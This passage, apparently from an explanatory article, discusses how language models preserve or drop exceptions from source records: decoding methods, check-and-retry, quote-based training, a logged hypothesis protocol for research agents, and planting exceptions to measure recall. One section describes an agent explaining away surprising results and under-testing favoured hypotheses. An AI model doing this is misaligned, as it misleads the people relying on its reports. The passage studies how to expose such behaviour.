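On ordinary passages, Accept-or-Repair spoiled only four of 24,639 initially correct answers. The program's check was also better at choosing which answers to repair than the model was when asked to check its own work. For tables, however, the check would again need the cell's location.

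Checking and retrying doesn't require the model's token probabilities, which contrastive decoding needs and which are often unavailable for the newest commercial models. When the retries used only the instruction to rely on the passage, the average score fell by at least three points but was still higher than that of every other method in the comparison.

Contrast may not be the most important part. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) built a system that chooses for each token between the model's predictions with and without the source, and blends them only when neither is clear. It blended them for just 1 to 2% of tokens. On 100 questions about passages with a swapped answer, the full system scored 51%, while the model scored 52% when it simply read the passage.

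These studies also have goals other than faithful reporting. Jiang and colleagues give models a passage that names Lyon as the capital of France and reward the answer "Paris". A faithful report of the passage would give "Lyon", so a system that does well on this test could be worse at preserving exceptions.

Training can also make models follow the source. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to prefer answers that quote the source directly. With 365 training examples, three models scored 89 to 93% on passages that contradict common knowledge, 12 to 25 points above the best alternative. However, most of the training examples came from the same benchmark as those passages, which may have raised the scores. On another benchmark, a rival method trained on that benchmark's data usually did better. Strict quotation can make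 text less fluent.

Pictures contain no text to compare with an answer. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models about unrealistic counts, accuracy rose slightly on altered pictures and hardly changed on normal ones.

### Make an agent record its evidence

An agent can copy every result correctly and still explain away the surprising one. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol to make this visible. The agent records a probability that each hypothesis is true, and can change it only by attaching a piece of evidence and explaining the change. Software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above, and as refuted only at 20% or below. The log is permanent, so evidence that the agent considers too weak to count stays in the record.

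The protocol was tested mainly with GPT-5.5, which had to explain why a simulation program prefers certain crystal structures for certain compounds. In one case, the agent gave a textbook explanation a 50% chance of being true, which fell to 14% after its tests. A revised version of the explanation fell from 58% to 18%. A reader can follow both failures in the log.

For comparison, an agent with ordinary planning tools spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. But it had no specific place to record a probability, so it may have updated its beliefs without recording it. The comparison doesn't show whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions, because it covers only how the agents worked.

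Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported, which is a worrying limit of the protocol. Takahara and Mizoguchi say that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested them severely enough. The first explanation has some support, since new hypotheses started at 35% on average, while those that combined earlier hypotheses, which usually had evidence behind them, started at 81%. But the agent also judged its own evidence, and a strong expectation makes a surprising result easy to dismiss. A better test would give the agent a plausible but false hypothesis and check whether the agent rejects it after seeing the evidence.

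The protocol also can't preserve a result that the agent never attaches. In one of three runs with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but attached none of the results.

### Separate the record from the interpretation

If a report has only one field for each value, the writer must choose between what the record contains and what is probably true. With two fields, the writer can report both. For the clerk's suspicious entry, the first field would give the recorded value, 71, which a program can copy. The second would say that the true value has an 83% probability of being 17, because the clerk sometimes swaps digits. Someone with a second clerk's entry could then revise the estimate.

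There seems to be no direct test of such reports. The closest is the "flawed" status that helped models reject impossible engineering problems.

Requiring a list of exceptions would help prevent omissions. In the home-monitoring study, flags in the prompt were not enough on their own. A program could list every blood pressure reading outside the normal range, and the model would have to include each one or give a reason for dismissing it. The program could then check that no reading was missing, which would be easier than asking a second model to find an omission in prose.

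But a program finds only the exceptions it was written to find. A simple range check, for example, would have missed the gauge reading in the beam problem. So the model also needs space to add exceptions that the program missed.

If the report goes to another model, the list of exceptions should go with it unchanged, along with a link to the original record. A quality filter can't replace the list because it may remove surprising but correct data as well as mistakes.

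### Plant exceptions and count what survives

A company can measure how well its reporting system keeps exceptions by planting some in copies of real records. It should plant them at several frequencies, because a system that reports common exceptions may miss rare ones. It should also include records with no exceptions to measure false alarms. The models should get their usual prompts, since a warning would make them more likely to report exceptions.

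Suppose a company tests its system on 400 machine logs of 1,000 readings each. It plants no exceptions in the first 100 logs, one per log in the next 100, then ten and finally 100. These results are invented:

| Exceptions per log | Planted | Reported | Recall | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 200 | 0% |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 200 | 23% |
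| 10 | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 200 | 81% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 200 | 98% |

Recall is the share of planted exceptions that reach the final report. If the company had tested only the last group, it would have concluded that the system works well. With one exception per log, recall is only 60% and more than three-quarters of the system's alarms are false, even though it raises just two false alarms per log throughout.

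The number of planted exceptions limits how precise the result can be. With 60 of 100 reported, the true recall is probably between 50% and 70%. If the company had planted only ten and the system had reported six, the range would be about 30% to 80%.

The company should then find out what happened to the 40 missing exceptions. If the first summary contained 90 of the 100, the weekly report 65 and the final answer 60, most of the loss happened in the weekly report, so the company should fix that step first. It should also count how many of the missing readings the system replaced with normal values and how many it garbled or never mentioned. Replacement with normal values could point to regularization. If the model gives the right value when asked directly about a missing reading, better copying won't help much, but requiring a list of exceptions might.

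The planted exceptions should also include both good and bad news, and only some should look like typing errors. Otherwise, the company could end up with a system that is good at finding only one type of exception.

### Would this bury the reader?

One objection to listing every oddity is that people wouldn't want to read the whole list. At two false alarms per log, a factory that produces 1,000 logs a day would get 2,000 false alarms a day.

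A report can limit the exceptions in its main text and keep the full list in an attachment. A doctor could read "three readings above 140, highest 177" and open the list only if necessary. Similar exceptions can also be grouped, so that 20 similar faults from the same sensor take only one line. The full list remains useful even if nobody reads it at first, because a later search can find patterns such as a pump that stops briefly on every shift.

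To decide what deserves attention, a company can compare the cost of checking an exception with the expected cost of ignoring it. An exception is worth checking if

p · M > C

where p is the probability that it is real, M is the cost of missing a real one and C is the cost of the check. Suppose the suspicious 71 has a 17% chance of being right and a check takes five minutes. If missing a real fault would cost ten hours of work, the expected loss is about 100 minutes, so the 71 belongs in the main text. If it would cost only 20 minutes, the expected loss is about three minutes and the attached list is enough.

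This rule's weakness is that the model may have to estimate p. A model biased toward normal readings will set p too low and hide real exceptions. With ten hours at stake, the 71 would be worth checking even if it had only a 1% chance of being right, so moderate errors in p don't matter there. Where such errors could change the decision, the company should base p on past checks instead of the model's estimate.
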